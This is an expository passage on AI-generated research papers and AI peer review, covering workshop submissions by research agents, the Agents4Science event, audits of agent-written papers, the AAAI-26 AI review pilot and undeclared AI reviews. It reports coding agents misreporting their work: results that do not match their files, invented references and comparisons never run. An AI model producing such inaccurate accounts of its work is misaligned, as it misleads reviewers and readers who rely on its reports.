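The team also has to choose which papers to send, and if people pick the best of many outputs, the trial measures their judgement as well as the system's. After the reviews, the team can publish an accepted paper or withdraw it. Withdrawing it keeps doubtful work out of the literature, but may end the process before an organiser has confirmed the acceptance.

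Reviewers may receive only the paper, or also the code, data and logs behind it. Reviewing the paper alone is closer to normal practice, but reviewers are then unlikely to notice if its reported numbers don't match its experimental results.

### The AI Scientist at an ICLR workshop

Lu and colleagues submitted three AI-generated papers to one venue, an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which invites work on how deep learning fails in practice. They had permission from ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers, and approval from the University of British Columbia's ethics board. According to *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), by Sakana AI, the Tokyo company behind the system, the team chose to submit three after talking to the organisers, to avoid overburdening reviewers. The workshop reviewed 43 papers, and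 its reviewers knew that some were AI-generated but not which ones.

Nobody edited the three papers, but people selected them. The supplement by Lu and colleagues gives the numbers at each stage.

| Submitted paper | Ideas generated | Experiments attempted | Write-ups produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training penalty meant to improve generalization | 25, shared with the next paper | 8 | 24 |
| Calibration with noisy labels | the same 25 | 6 | 7 |
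| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |

At each stage, the team kept one item per paper. It dropped ideas that didn't fit the workshop, experiments whose code failed or didn't test the idea, and drafts with broken citations or missing figures. In total, 161 ideas and 37 write-ups led to three submissions. Lu and colleagues point out that the same three papers would have existed without this filtering, at a greater total cost. But if the team had submitted all 37 write-ups, the share accepted would probably have been much lower than one in three.

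The paper on the training penalty received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 put it in the top 45% of submissions and above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The other two papers did not reach that threshold. The team had agreed in advance to withdraw all three whatever the outcome, so the organisers never wrote a meta-review. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted the training-penalty paper, though Sakana AI acknowledges that they could still have rejected it.

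The scores are not all equally reliable. In the two reviews that Lu and colleagues reproduce, the reviewer who gave the 7 was fairly confident. The other gave a 6 with a confidence of 2, which on the review form means the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

The team also judged its own papers against the standards of the main ICLR conference and concluded that none would qualify. It considered the accepted paper borderline even for a workshop. Jeff Clune told Scientific American that the papers were "okay but not great". In the same article, Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said that a mediocre graduate student could also get one paper in three into a venue that accepts 70%.

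The arithmetic supports Schneider. If each of three papers has a 70% chance of acceptance, at least one is accepted 97% of the time. At 20% each, at least one is still accepted about half the time (1 − 0.8³ = 0.49). The trial therefore can't distinguish a system that writes ordinary workshop papers from one that writes considerably worse papers. With three ordinary papers, at most one would be accepted about 22% of the time.

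### Carl, Zochi and the consent of reviewers

Two companies announced similar successes in 2025, with more human help. The startup Autoscience Institute built a research agent called Carl. AI News (2025) reports that ICLR accepted Carl's papers in its Tiny Papers track, which is for very short work. Autoscience's staff told Carl at certain stages whether to continue or stop, and they corrected citations and formatting. For the first paper, they also helped write the related work section and polish the language.

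Sakana AI notes that the reviewers of Carl's papers on average recommended rejection, and that the track accepted them anyway because it aims to be inclusive. In an article by Buntz (2025) in the trade magazine R&D World, Autoscience replies that ICLR workshops accepted three of Carl's four submissions, compared with one of Sakana's three, and that Carl's papers went through meta-review. An ICLR workshop later accepted a full-length paper by an improved version of Carl, and Autoscience says the paper needed only minor edits to citations and formatting. Each company is describing a competitor, and the comparison covers only seven papers.

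Zochi, an agent built by the company Intology, met a higher standard. Intology announced that the main proceedings of ACL 2025 had accepted Zochi's paper, and called Zochi the first AI system to pass peer review independently at a conference of that rank. The word "independently" is generous, because people verified the results before submission and dealt with the reviewers, according to Scientific American. The AI Scientist's workshop had no stage for replying to reviewers. Zochi's acceptance is better evidence of what an agent can do with a capable research team than of what it can do alone.

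AI News lists the checks Autoscience made before submitting, including rerunning Carl's experiments, but mentions no permission from the organisers and no notice to reviewers. Submitting without permission or notice uses volunteers' time without their consent. People review partly because others review for them, and a program can't reciprocate. The company also benefits from the reviewers' work. Eliot Cowan, Autoscience's founder, told Buntz that peer review builds credibility for the automated scientists the company is developing.

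Autoscience withdrew the papers after the workshops accepted them, to avoid controversy while conferences worked out their rules. This kept the papers out of the proceedings, but reviewers had already spent time on them. The company argues that legitimate results belong in the public record whether a person or an AI produced them. That is a reasonable argument for publication, but it doesn't settle who should do the unpaid checking. A handful of papers takes up little of reviewers' time, but the objection to using their time this way becomes more serious if every company with a new agent tests it the same way.

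Reviewers in a blind trial can't give full consent, because telling them which papers are AI-generated would end the blinding. The ICLR workshop's general warning allowed for partial consent. Only three of the 43 papers (7%) were AI-generated, but reviewers may have suspected many more, which would be unfair to the human authors. Another solution is to hold a separate event whose reviewers know that every submission comes from an AI system.

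### Agents4Science

Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, describe Agents4Science, an online event they organised in October 2025. Every paper had to have an AI system as its first author, and people could be co-authors. The organisers desk-rejected 62 of the 315 submissions as incomplete. Three AI reviewers, built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, scored each of the remaining 253 papers from 1 to 6. Each of the 79 papers that averaged at least 4.0 went to one human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers weighed both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers, or 19% of the complete submissions.

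The three AI reviewers scored the papers quite differently, with averages of 2.30 for GPT-5, 3.0 for Claude and 4.23 for Gemini across all the papers. On the 79 papers with a human review, GPT-5 differed from the human score by an average of 0.91 points, Claude by 1.09 and Gemini by 2.73. Gemini called one paper groundbreaking and technically flawless, while the paper's human reviewer suspected that the authors had left some experiments unfinished or shown only the favourable results.

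Bianchi and colleagues don't report the average human score, but the gap between Gemini's scores and the human scores limits how high it could be. The maximum score is 6, so if Gemini scored nearly every paper higher than the experts did, the human scores averaged at most about 3.3. These papers all had an AI average of 4.0 or more, so the experts probably thought much less of them than the AI reviewers did. No human expert reviewed the other 174 papers, so the trial can't show how many good papers the AI reviewers rejected.

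Authors also reported how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages, from hypothesis to writing. Papers count as AI-generated here if AI did most of the work at every stage. They made up 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of accepted papers, so they did about as well as the rest. Papers where AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage did worse. They made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers, which implies an acceptance rate of around 12%, compared with 21% for all the others. The lower rate is based on only about seven accepted papers and on the authors' own estimates of AI's share of the work. It may be lower because human help improved the other papers, or because better researchers were less willing to leave everything to an agent.

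The Agents4Science conference's *Paper Submissions* (2025) covers rejected papers as well as accepted ones, along with AI and human scores, the reported level of AI involvement and the results of an automated code audit. This gives outsiders far more to work with than a company's announcement of a single acceptance.

### Reading the paper and reading the code

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judgements of the text of AI-generated papers with judgements of the work behind it. They had three coding agents each produce three papers in each of 13 areas of computer science, for a total of 117. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.4) and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code (K2.5). Each agent chose its own question, ran experiments on a single graphics card or on ordinary processors, and wrote the paper.

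The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI reviewer that reads only the manuscript, then scored every paper from 0 to 10. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, close to the 5.42 average for human submissions to ICLR 2025. The human average comes from the same software's scores for a sample of accepted papers, which averaged 5.59, and a sample of rejected papers, which averaged 5.34, weighted by ICLR's acceptance rate.

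The three agents wrote a second set of reviews with access to each paper's code and logs. Claude Code's average score fell by 0.85 to 4.60 and Codex's by 0.42 to 4.51, which nearly closed the gap between them. Two of the study's authors then went through every paper and its files to check whether the reported numbers matched the saved results, whether the code contained what the paper described, and whether the references were real.

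| Problem found by the study's authors | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results or settings that don't match the files | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| False references, including wrong details for real works | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Too few experiments to support the claims | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Planned experiments missing from the work | 21% | 18% | 33% |

The first row comes to about 44 of the 117 papers. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 met the standard of a leading venue.

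Kimi Code's papers could mislead readers who judged them by appearance. They had the most equations and theorems per paper, but they were also the shortest and averaged fewer than one figure each. Some reported comparisons with existing methods that the agent had never run. Codex reported its work much more honestly but often tested too little, and it described many of its papers as pilot studies.

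Access to the files may explain only part of the drop in scores, because the second set of reviews also came from different AI systems with different instructions. A cleaner test would have the same reviewers score each paper with and without its code. Zhang and colleagues also didn't run artifact reviews on the human ICLR papers, whose scores might also fall if reviewers had access to their files. The text-only reviewer was poor at distinguishing accepted from rejected ICLR papers, scoring them only 0.25 points apart, compared with 1.52 for human reviewers.

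The manual audit is stronger evidence because a reported number either matches the results file or doesn't. The auditors knew that every paper was AI-generated, but this matters less for checking numbers than it would for judging originality. When Codex repeated part of the work on faster hardware, its average score in the artifact reviews fell from 4.51 to 4.26.

### Newer agents with more time

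The papers in that study cost about $9 each to make. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave newer agents much larger budgets. The agents worked on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of model usage and additional money for graphics cards. Researchers from the original teams then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

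These reviewers knew the papers were AI-generated. They had also spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the work in more depth than a conference reviewer who spends a few hours on a paper. They gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the tabular-data paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and wrote complete papers without help, but they made poor research decisions. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, but they abandoned the ambitious ones after small tests. The agent working on the persona question planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They had AI reviewers criticise their drafts, but mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the experiments. Both papers ran onto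 a tenth page, for which NeurIPS would have desk-rejected them.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers were co-authors of the study who also had reasons to prefer their own approach. Before the runs, twelve collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance of a weak accept or better. If that was right for each paper, both would be rejected about half the time (0.7² = 0.49), so the two rejections alone are weak evidence. The written reviews are more informative because they identify specific errors in reasoning, and a repeat of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews and logs so that other experts could dispute the assessments.

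The main faults seem to have changed since 2025. The AI Scientist's developers had to discard runs whose code crashed and drafts with missing figures. By mid-2026, an agent could work for six days with little technical help, and its main weaknesses were in choosing experiments and recognising dead ends. It is less clear whether agents now misreport results less often. Kirgis and colleagues found no misreported results in two papers by Opus 4.8, but there would be about a 48% chance of this even if Opus 4.8 misreported as often as Claude Code did in the larger study.

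The result also concerns open-ended questions, where someone has to decide what evidence would answer them. Kirgis and colleagues cite several tasks with a fixed numerical goal on which agents have already beaten human experts. They plan to repeat their trial on more papers and with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

### Faults that reviewers caught and missed

Reviewers in these trials were good at spotting weak arguments and narrow experiments. Most of the faults they missed were in the code.

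| Fault | Who found it | What they had to look at |
|---|---|---|
| No clear reason why the penalty should work | workshop reviewers | the paper |
| Only one type of network tested | a workshop reviewer | the paper |
| Conclusion too broad for a few failed tests | an expert on the same question | the paper |
| Examples that looked hand-picked | an expert on the same question | the paper |
| Standard method credited to the wrong authors | the AI Scientist's developers | the paper |
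| Test data that overlapped with training data | the AI Scientist's developers | the code |
| Results that differed from the saved output | Zhang and colleagues | the paper and the logs |
| Comparisons that the agent never ran | Zhang and colleagues | the code and the logs |

The overlap in the AI Scientist's accepted paper is the most serious of the missed faults. The paper asked whether a penalty during training helps a network handle new combinations of familiar parts, using arithmetic expressions as the test. The program drew its training and test examples at random from the same source without removing duplicates, and about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set. Suppose a network gets every example right that it has already seen and half of the new ones. It would score

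0.57 × 100% + 0.43 × 50% = 78.5%

although its real ability on new examples is 50%. The paper reported that the penalty didn't help, and a test made up mostly of old examples is a poor way to establish that. Neither of the reviews that Lu and colleagues reproduce mentions the overlap. The team's own selection had included a check that the code correctly implemented the idea, so even a look at the code doesn't guarantee that someone will notice.

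One reviewer, who gave the paper a 7, also misunderstood the method. The program applied the penalty to the network's inputs after converting them to numbers, but the reviewer wrote that it applied to the network's internal state. The paper's description could be read that way, and the fluent text gave readers little reason to question it.

The reviewers were not unusually careless for a four-page workshop paper, and the team acknowledges in its workshop abstract for *The AI Scientist-v2* that verifying an AI system's output takes a lot of time. This is a reason for editors to ask for the code and raw results before assigning reviewers, and to have someone compare a few reported numbers with the files. That check takes much less expertise than judging the idea, and it would probably have exposed many of Kimi Code's papers.

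### How much an acceptance can show

An acceptance shows that a few reviewers, in the time they had, found a paper good enough for that venue. The AI Scientist's acceptance was an advance on earlier systems, because reviewers who knew that some submissions were AI-generated judged its paper competent. The acceptance doesn't establish that the paper's results were correct, and the overlap in the test data gives good reason to doubt them.

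It is also weak evidence of how often the system succeeds. One of three papers was accepted, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91% for the true acceptance rate, and that rate applies only to papers that people had already selected.

Someone who submits enough papers can get one accepted by chance, even at a main conference. In 2021, NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees. According to the figures in Lu and colleagues' supplement, the second committee accepted 96 of the 558 papers that the first had rejected, or 17%. If ten AI-generated papers each had that chance, at least one would get in about 85% of the time. Kirgis and colleagues point out that developers can submit many papers cheaply and report only the acceptances. An announced acceptance is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also says how many papers it submitted and to how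 many venues.

A more informative trial would fix the number of papers in advance, submit them without human selection and mix them with human papers. It would need far more than three papers, because estimating an acceptance rate of around 30% to within ten percentage points takes about 80. Reviewing 80 papers at 16 hours each, as in the earlier example, would take 1,280 hours of expert time, or $128,000 at $100 an hour. Checking the code and data carefully would take another 1,920 hours, at the three working days per paper that Gusev and Bernal Neira allowed for their own agents' output. The organisers would also have to find reviewers willing to do this work.

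## Dividing the checking between people and machines

Reviewing those 80 papers and checking their code would take 3,200 hours of expert time. Machines can already do part of that work. The largest test of how much they can do took place at AAAI-26, the conference that tripled its review committee when submissions doubled.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

Each of the 22,977 papers in full review at AAAI-26 received one clearly labelled AI review alongside its human reviews. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

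*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. It converted each PDF to text and gave a language model both versions. The model assessed the paper in five stages: story (how the paper frames the problem), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run Python code to test calculations in the evaluation and correctness stages, and search the web for related work in the significance stage. It then combined its findings into a draft review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and revised it. The organisers ran 30% of the papers through the five stages and inspected the output by hand before processing the rest.

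The system finished all the reviews in less than a day and cost less than $1 per paper, or under $23,000 for the whole conference. OpenAI donated the usage credits. At the rate used earlier, a four-hour human review costs $400.

Authors, reviewers and chairs filled in 5,834 questionnaires, each about one review, and rated statements on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored better than human reviews on six of nine criteria, with the biggest leads in spotting technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the reader hadn't considered (0.61). On the other three, respondents found AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues, contain technical errors and make unhelpful suggestions. About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Only 14% of the reviewers and chairs said that an AI review had changed their view of a paper.

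The questionnaires were voluntary, and only 2,009 were about AI reviews, fewer than one for every ten such reviews. Authors filled in 65% of the questionnaires about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors judge reviews of their own papers more harshly than other people do, this difference alone would lower the average for human reviews. The AI reviews' lead was larger among authors than among reviewers and chairs.

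Biswas and colleagues also had a language model plant 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference and measured how many the system caught.

| Type of planted error | Caught with one simple prompt | Caught by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

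In the controlled trials mentioned earlier, human reviewers caught between a quarter and a third of planted errors. That rate isn't directly comparable with the AI result, because the errors were different and a second model decided whether each AI review had caught its error. The AI test also counted only the errors caught, so it doesn't measure how many false criticisms an author would have to answer for each real error.

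### Which checks to hand over

Software can look up every reference in a paper, but a person has to check the ones it can't find. The tools described earlier wrongly flagged between 28% and 51% of the sound references.

Code is a good candidate for automation because human reviewers rarely open it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) examines AI and human reviews of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. The papers came with a median of 18 code files and a maximum of 8,285. One AI reviewer noticed that a chemistry program passed a matrix to a standard solver without checking that the solver could handle it. The reviewer then reproduced the failure with a small example. But AI reviewers also lost track of material spread across long papers and their supplementary files, which was one of the three main causes of their mistakes. A machine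 can take over the routine part of artifact review, comparing reported numbers with saved results, if a person looks at each mismatch.

A machine can flag possible problems in statistics and experimental design for a specialist to judge. The AAAI system caught three-quarters of the planted evaluation errors, but standards for an adequate experiment vary between fields. Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers often lacked knowledge of a subfield's conventions and tended to exaggerate minor issues.

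Ordinary written proofs need the same arrangement. The AAAI system missed about one in four planted correctness errors, so a person still needs to read the proof even when the AI review finds no errors.

A machine can also help a reviewer assess novelty by finding earlier work the reviewer doesn't know. Someone then has to decide whether the new paper differs from that work in a way that matters. The AAAI system could search the literature, but the most common complaint in the written survey comments was that its assessments of novelty, significance and impact were poor.

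People should continue to judge how important a paper is. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, argues that deciding whether a sound paper is important enough for a journal means judging what a field should read, and that an accountable person has to make that judgement. There is also no agreed answer to test a machine against. In Kim and colleagues' study, pairs of specialists agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but only 60% of the time on how significant it was. They would probably agree even less about the significance of a whole paper.

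### AI reviews compared with human reviews

Early tests of AI reviewers compared their verdicts with human ones. Lu and colleagues benchmarked the AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer against past conference decisions and found its accuracy comparable to that of human reviewers. This is a low bar, because when two committees reviewed the same papers in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, one rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Raw agreement can also be misleading, since a program that rejected everything would have matched 61% of the accept-or-reject decisions at ICLR 2026.

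In 2026, several teams compared the reviews themselves. King and Worthington used drafts that authors had sent to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts for feedback before journal submission. Kim and colleagues used published papers with public reviews. Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, in *AI as a peer reviewer*, used past submissions to a cardiology journal. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok used articles from BMJ Open, a medical journal.

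| Study | Papers | Human reviews | AI models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Worthington | 124 drafts | by well-paid experts | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in 132 of 134 pairs, and former editors did in 26 of 30 judgements |
| Kim and colleagues | 82 from Nature journals | by the top-rated reviewer of each paper | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro | 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were good on all three measures, against 48.2% |
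| Zancanaro and colleagues | 40 in cardiology | by ordinary journal reviewers | Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini | Two editors rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria |
| Rajakumar and colleagues | 119 from BMJ Open | by ordinary journal reviewers | ChatGPT | The human reviews raised more detailed and varied points |

King and Worthington gave AI reviews a hard test against human ones. In a survey, 88% of the authors who responded rated their human review as high or very high quality. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, GPT-5.5 judged each pair of reviews in both orders, and the AI review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. The AI reviews still led when the researchers rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and when they gave GPT-5.5 the manuscripts along with the reviews.

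EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) points out that the three former editors hadn't read the manuscripts. They could tell whether a review seemed thorough and useful, but often not whether it was right. *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) adds that they may not have been specialists in the papers' topics, and objects that a language model drew up the judging criteria and that nearly all the papers were quantitative. King directs the institute that runs rapidPeer, but the finding that rapidPeer's paid reviewers did worse than a model does little to promote the service.

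Kim and colleagues used better-qualified judges, recruiting 45 scientists and matching each paper to someone in its subfield. The scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms individually rather than judging each review as a whole. To count as fully good, a criticism had to be correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. 53.1% of Claude Opus 4.5's criticisms and 50.2% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's met this standard, and neither rate was reliably different from that of the top-rated human reviewers.

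Comparing percentages favours the AI reviewers in one respect, because Kim and colleagues limited them to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers wrote nearly nine on average. A reviewer who can make only five points will usually keep the strongest. The scientists gave 544 fully good ratings to criticisms by the top-rated human reviewers and 259 to those by GPT-5.2. An author would therefore have received about twice as many good criticisms from the top-rated human reviewer as from GPT-5.2, along with more weak ones.

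The two studies also differ on accuracy. In King and Worthington's audit, 5.5% of the claims in AI reviews were marked wrong (57 of 1,039), compared with 15.9% in human reviews (152 of 956). In Kim and colleagues' study, 13.8% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were wrong or unclear, compared with 7.7% for the top-rated human reviewers and 20.9% for the lowest-rated.

Part of the difference may be real progress, since Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than any of the models Kim and colleagues tested. But the definitions of an error also differ. King and Worthington counted a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. A criticism that ignores a subfield's conventions can pass that test even if a scientist from the subfield would mark it as wrong. Ignorance of such conventions is one of the main weaknesses Kim and colleagues found in AI reviewers, so the audit probably missed some of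 the AI's mistakes. It may have missed some human mistakes for the same reason.

In the cardiology study by Zancanaro and colleagues, two investigators first rewrote all the reviews in a common format to hide which ones came from AI. The editors then gave the AI reviews an average of 13.2 points out of 14, compared with 11.4 for the human reviews. But the AI's recommendations matched 67.5% of the journal's final decisions, and those of the majority of human reviewers matched 71.9%. There were too few papers for this difference to be reliable, and the human reviewers had an advantage because the journal's editors had their reviews when making the decisions. Neither group was good at stopping weak papers. The AI recommended rejection for 12 of the 20 papers that the journal rejected, and the human majority did so for 9 of 16.

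Rajakumar and colleagues conclude that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks critical judgement and awareness of context. Early results from the BMJ's journals are more favourable. In Alahdab, Franco and colleagues' *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, an editor scored AI reviews 4.1 out of 5 for identifying strengths and weaknesses, compared with 2.7 for human reviews. The comparison covers only five manuscripts and uses models from 2024 and 2025.

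AI reviewers do best in these studies when the judges reward thorough, constructive advice. Turner distinguishes giving this advice from the other purpose of review, helping editors decide what to publish. King and Worthington didn't test how well AI reviews help editors decide, and rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal. King and Worthington also didn't measure whether authors improved their papers after reading the AI reviews. The evidence for using AI to advise authors is therefore much stronger than the evidence for letting it choose papers, but an editor faced with thousands of AI-generated submissions mainly needs help choosing.

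Adding more AI reviewers to a paper helps less than adding more people, because AI reviewers repeat each other more often. Kim and colleagues found that two AI reviewers raised the same criticism in 21.0% of the pairs they compared, against 3.1% for two human reviewers. Together, the three AI reviewers covered only 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms. But a single AI reviewer covered about as many of a human reviewer's points as a second human did (27.1% and 25.8%). No human had raised about a quarter of the AI criticisms.

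An organiser could therefore replace one of four human reviews with an AI review and lose little variety. For 1,000 papers at four hours per review, this would save 4,000 hours, or $400,000 at the earlier rate. Replacing all four would save four times as much, but each paper would get four very similar reviews. The way a paper is presented can also bias AI reviews.

### Undeclared AI reviews

Some reviewers already use AI to write their reviews without telling anyone. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that a detector from the company Pangram classified 15,899 ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-written. More than half of all the reviews showed some AI involvement, including editing. Pangram sells detection software, so it benefits from attention to the problem. But when it ran the detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, the detector didn't classify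 any fully human review as fully AI-written.

At that rate, most authors were affected. If the AI-written reviews were spread at random and each paper had four reviews, the chance that a paper got at least one is

1 − 0.79⁴ = 61%

and about one paper in five got two or more. The AI-written reviews were longer than the others and gave higher scores, which suggests that reviewers had left the judgement to the model as well as the writing.

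The problem extends beyond machine learning. Nearly 40% of reviews at Organization Science, a management journal, now contain some AI-generated text, according to Scalene, a newsletter about peer review.

ICLR had area chairs recheck the flagged reviews. It also warned that reviewers who posted false claims or invented references could have their own submissions desk-rejected, and it asked authors to report such reviews to the chairs confidentially.

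For 2026, ICML let authors either require reviewers to follow Policy A, which banned language models, or allow them to follow Policy B, which permitted some use. Reviewers also stated which policy they would follow, and anyone whose own paper was under Policy A had to be willing to review under it. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 reciprocal reviewers broke the rules. The rejections also affected co-authors who had done nothing wrong.

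An author who receives an undeclared AI review loses the expert opinion that the conference promised. Emi points out that many authors have already asked a language model to criticise their paper, so the review may only repeat what they have read. Authors still have to answer it, and one ICLR author reported receiving a review with 40 AI-generated questions. The reviewer may also have shared the unpublished manuscript with an outside company.

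Area chairs can be misled too, because two AI-written reviews of the same paper are more likely to share a criticism than two human ones, and a chair may take the repetition as independent confirmation. At AAAI-26, AI-written reviews were labelled, so chairs could allow for this, and each paper had only one.

### Computer-checked proofs

Lean can check the steps of a mathematical proof without relying on the opinion of a reviewer or a language model. It is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step fails. If the paper in the earlier example had included a Lean version of its proof, the reviewer would not have needed to ask how a squared term disappeared between two lines.

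On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The result implies that for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard method, and computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can solve NP-hard problems. The proof comes with a Lean version, so an error in its logic is very unlikely. But apparently no human had understood more than a few of the proofs by the next day, when Aaronson (2026) wrote about the release in *The Mathocalypse*. Aaronson quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years and found much of the written proof unclear.

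A reader still has to check that the formal theorem means what the paper claims. Suppose a theorem concerns all networks with a certain property, but a mistake in the definition means no network has it. Lean will accept the proof, because any claim about all members of an empty set is true. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that an earlier OpenAI release of ten results with Lean proofs still needed a mathematician to compare each formal statement with the original problem and judge whether the result mattered.

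Checking the translation is much less work than checking the proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post about that earlier release, notes that readers can do it from twelve formal statements without going through 249 pages. They also have to read the definitions behind those statements, which requires knowing both Lean and the subject.

Lean can't give other researchers the understanding they need to reuse an idea, or rank 372 results by importance. A journal that accepts a computer-checked proof still has to ask for an explanation that people can follow, and find someone to read it.

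Many proofs have no Lean version and still need ordinary review. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results from the October release, repeats OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Lean is also of little use for papers that rest on experiments, as most machine-learning papers do. It can verify a theorem about a training method, but not that the authors ran the experiment they describe.

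### Audit by sampling

When a machine does the first check on every paper, people can measure its mistakes by carefully checking a random sample. Suppose an AI reviewer examines 1,000 AI-generated papers, finds serious faults in 200 and passes the other 800. People then draw 60 of those 800 at random and check everything, including the code and data. If they find serious faults in three, the estimated number of faulty papers among the 800 is

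3 ÷ 60 × 800 = 40

At three working days per paper, the audit takes 1,440 hours, compared with 19,200 hours to check all 800. The estimate is rough, because three faulty papers in a sample of 60 are consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 14%, or between 8 and 111 faulty papers among the 800. A sample four times as large would roughly halve the width of that range. Even if none of the 60 papers had faults, up to about 39 of the 800 could still be faulty.

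The organisers should also sample the 200 papers that the machine rejected, since their authors have the most to lose. If people check 40 of them and find that 10 are sound, the machine has probably rejected about 50 sound papers. The organisers would then need people to read the rest of the rejected papers, or at least to hear appeals.

The papers for the audit have to be chosen at random, because people who choose papers that look suspicious will overestimate the number of faults, and people who choose familiar topics may miss the worst ones. Auditors should finish their own check before they see the AI review, so that it doesn't influence them. AI reviewers often raise the same points, so a second one may well overlook the same faults and is a poor substitute for a human auditor. The organisers also need to repeat the audit when the reviewing model or the systems that write the papers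 change, because the old error rate may no longer apply.

Random audits can also deter people from submitting papers they haven't checked. In the example, each paper that passes the machine check has a 7.5% chance of an audit. Someone with one faulty paper will probably avoid one, but someone with 20 has a 79% chance that people will check at least one of them. If a faulty paper leads the organisers to check everything else by the same submitter, the risk falls mainly on those who submit in bulk.

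## Turning peer reviews into training data

Reviews need a good deal of preparation before developers can train a model on them, because conferences and journals store them for authors and editors, who already know which draft a comment refers to.

### What a usable record contains

A complete record contains the draft the reviewers read, the text and scores of each review, the authors' reply and the final decision. The area chair's meta-review and the reviewers' stated confidence are also useful. For AI-generated papers, a record should also include the code and other artifacts, since most of the faults reviewers missed in the trials were in the code. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) compares several sources and finds that ICLR's records are complete from 2017 to 2025, while many from NeurIPS and the main language-technology conferences lack meta-reviews or final decisions.

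Each review should be paired with the draft the reviewer read, and finding that draft is often the hardest part. Suppose a reviewer complains that a paper never compares its method with the standard one, and the authors add the comparison in a revised PDF. If a developer pairs the complaint with the revised PDF, the model learns to criticise papers for leaving out things they contain. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), ICLR doesn't keep the PDFs that reviewers first saw. The study sampled 50 submissions to ICLR 2026, downloading them after the decisions came out but before revised versions appeared. For the journal Nature Communications, it used 31 papers whose authors had posted the submitted manuscript on a preprint server.

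Reviews can also change during the discussion. Yang, Wei and Pei (2025), in *Paper Copilot*, point out that OpenReview overwrites the earlier versions, so they save dated copies throughout. Without these copies, the score may not match the text. For example, a reviewer may list five reasons to reject a paper, accept the authors' answers and raise the score to 8 without rewriting the review. Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, left final scores out of their training set for this reason.

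In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) matched each paper's first submission to its first reviews and scores. They used 4,011 papers from ICLR 2025 for training and validation and 1,000 from ICLR 2026 for testing. Splitting the papers by year makes it less likely that the test papers or their published reviews were in the underlying language model's original training data.

The developer also has to turn each PDF into text. Su and colleagues kept the section structure and removed authors' names, acknowledgements, references and appendices. These cuts make papers short enough for the model, but some criticisms then refer to missing pages. The example ICLR review described earlier questions a proof on page 18, which these cuts would remove.

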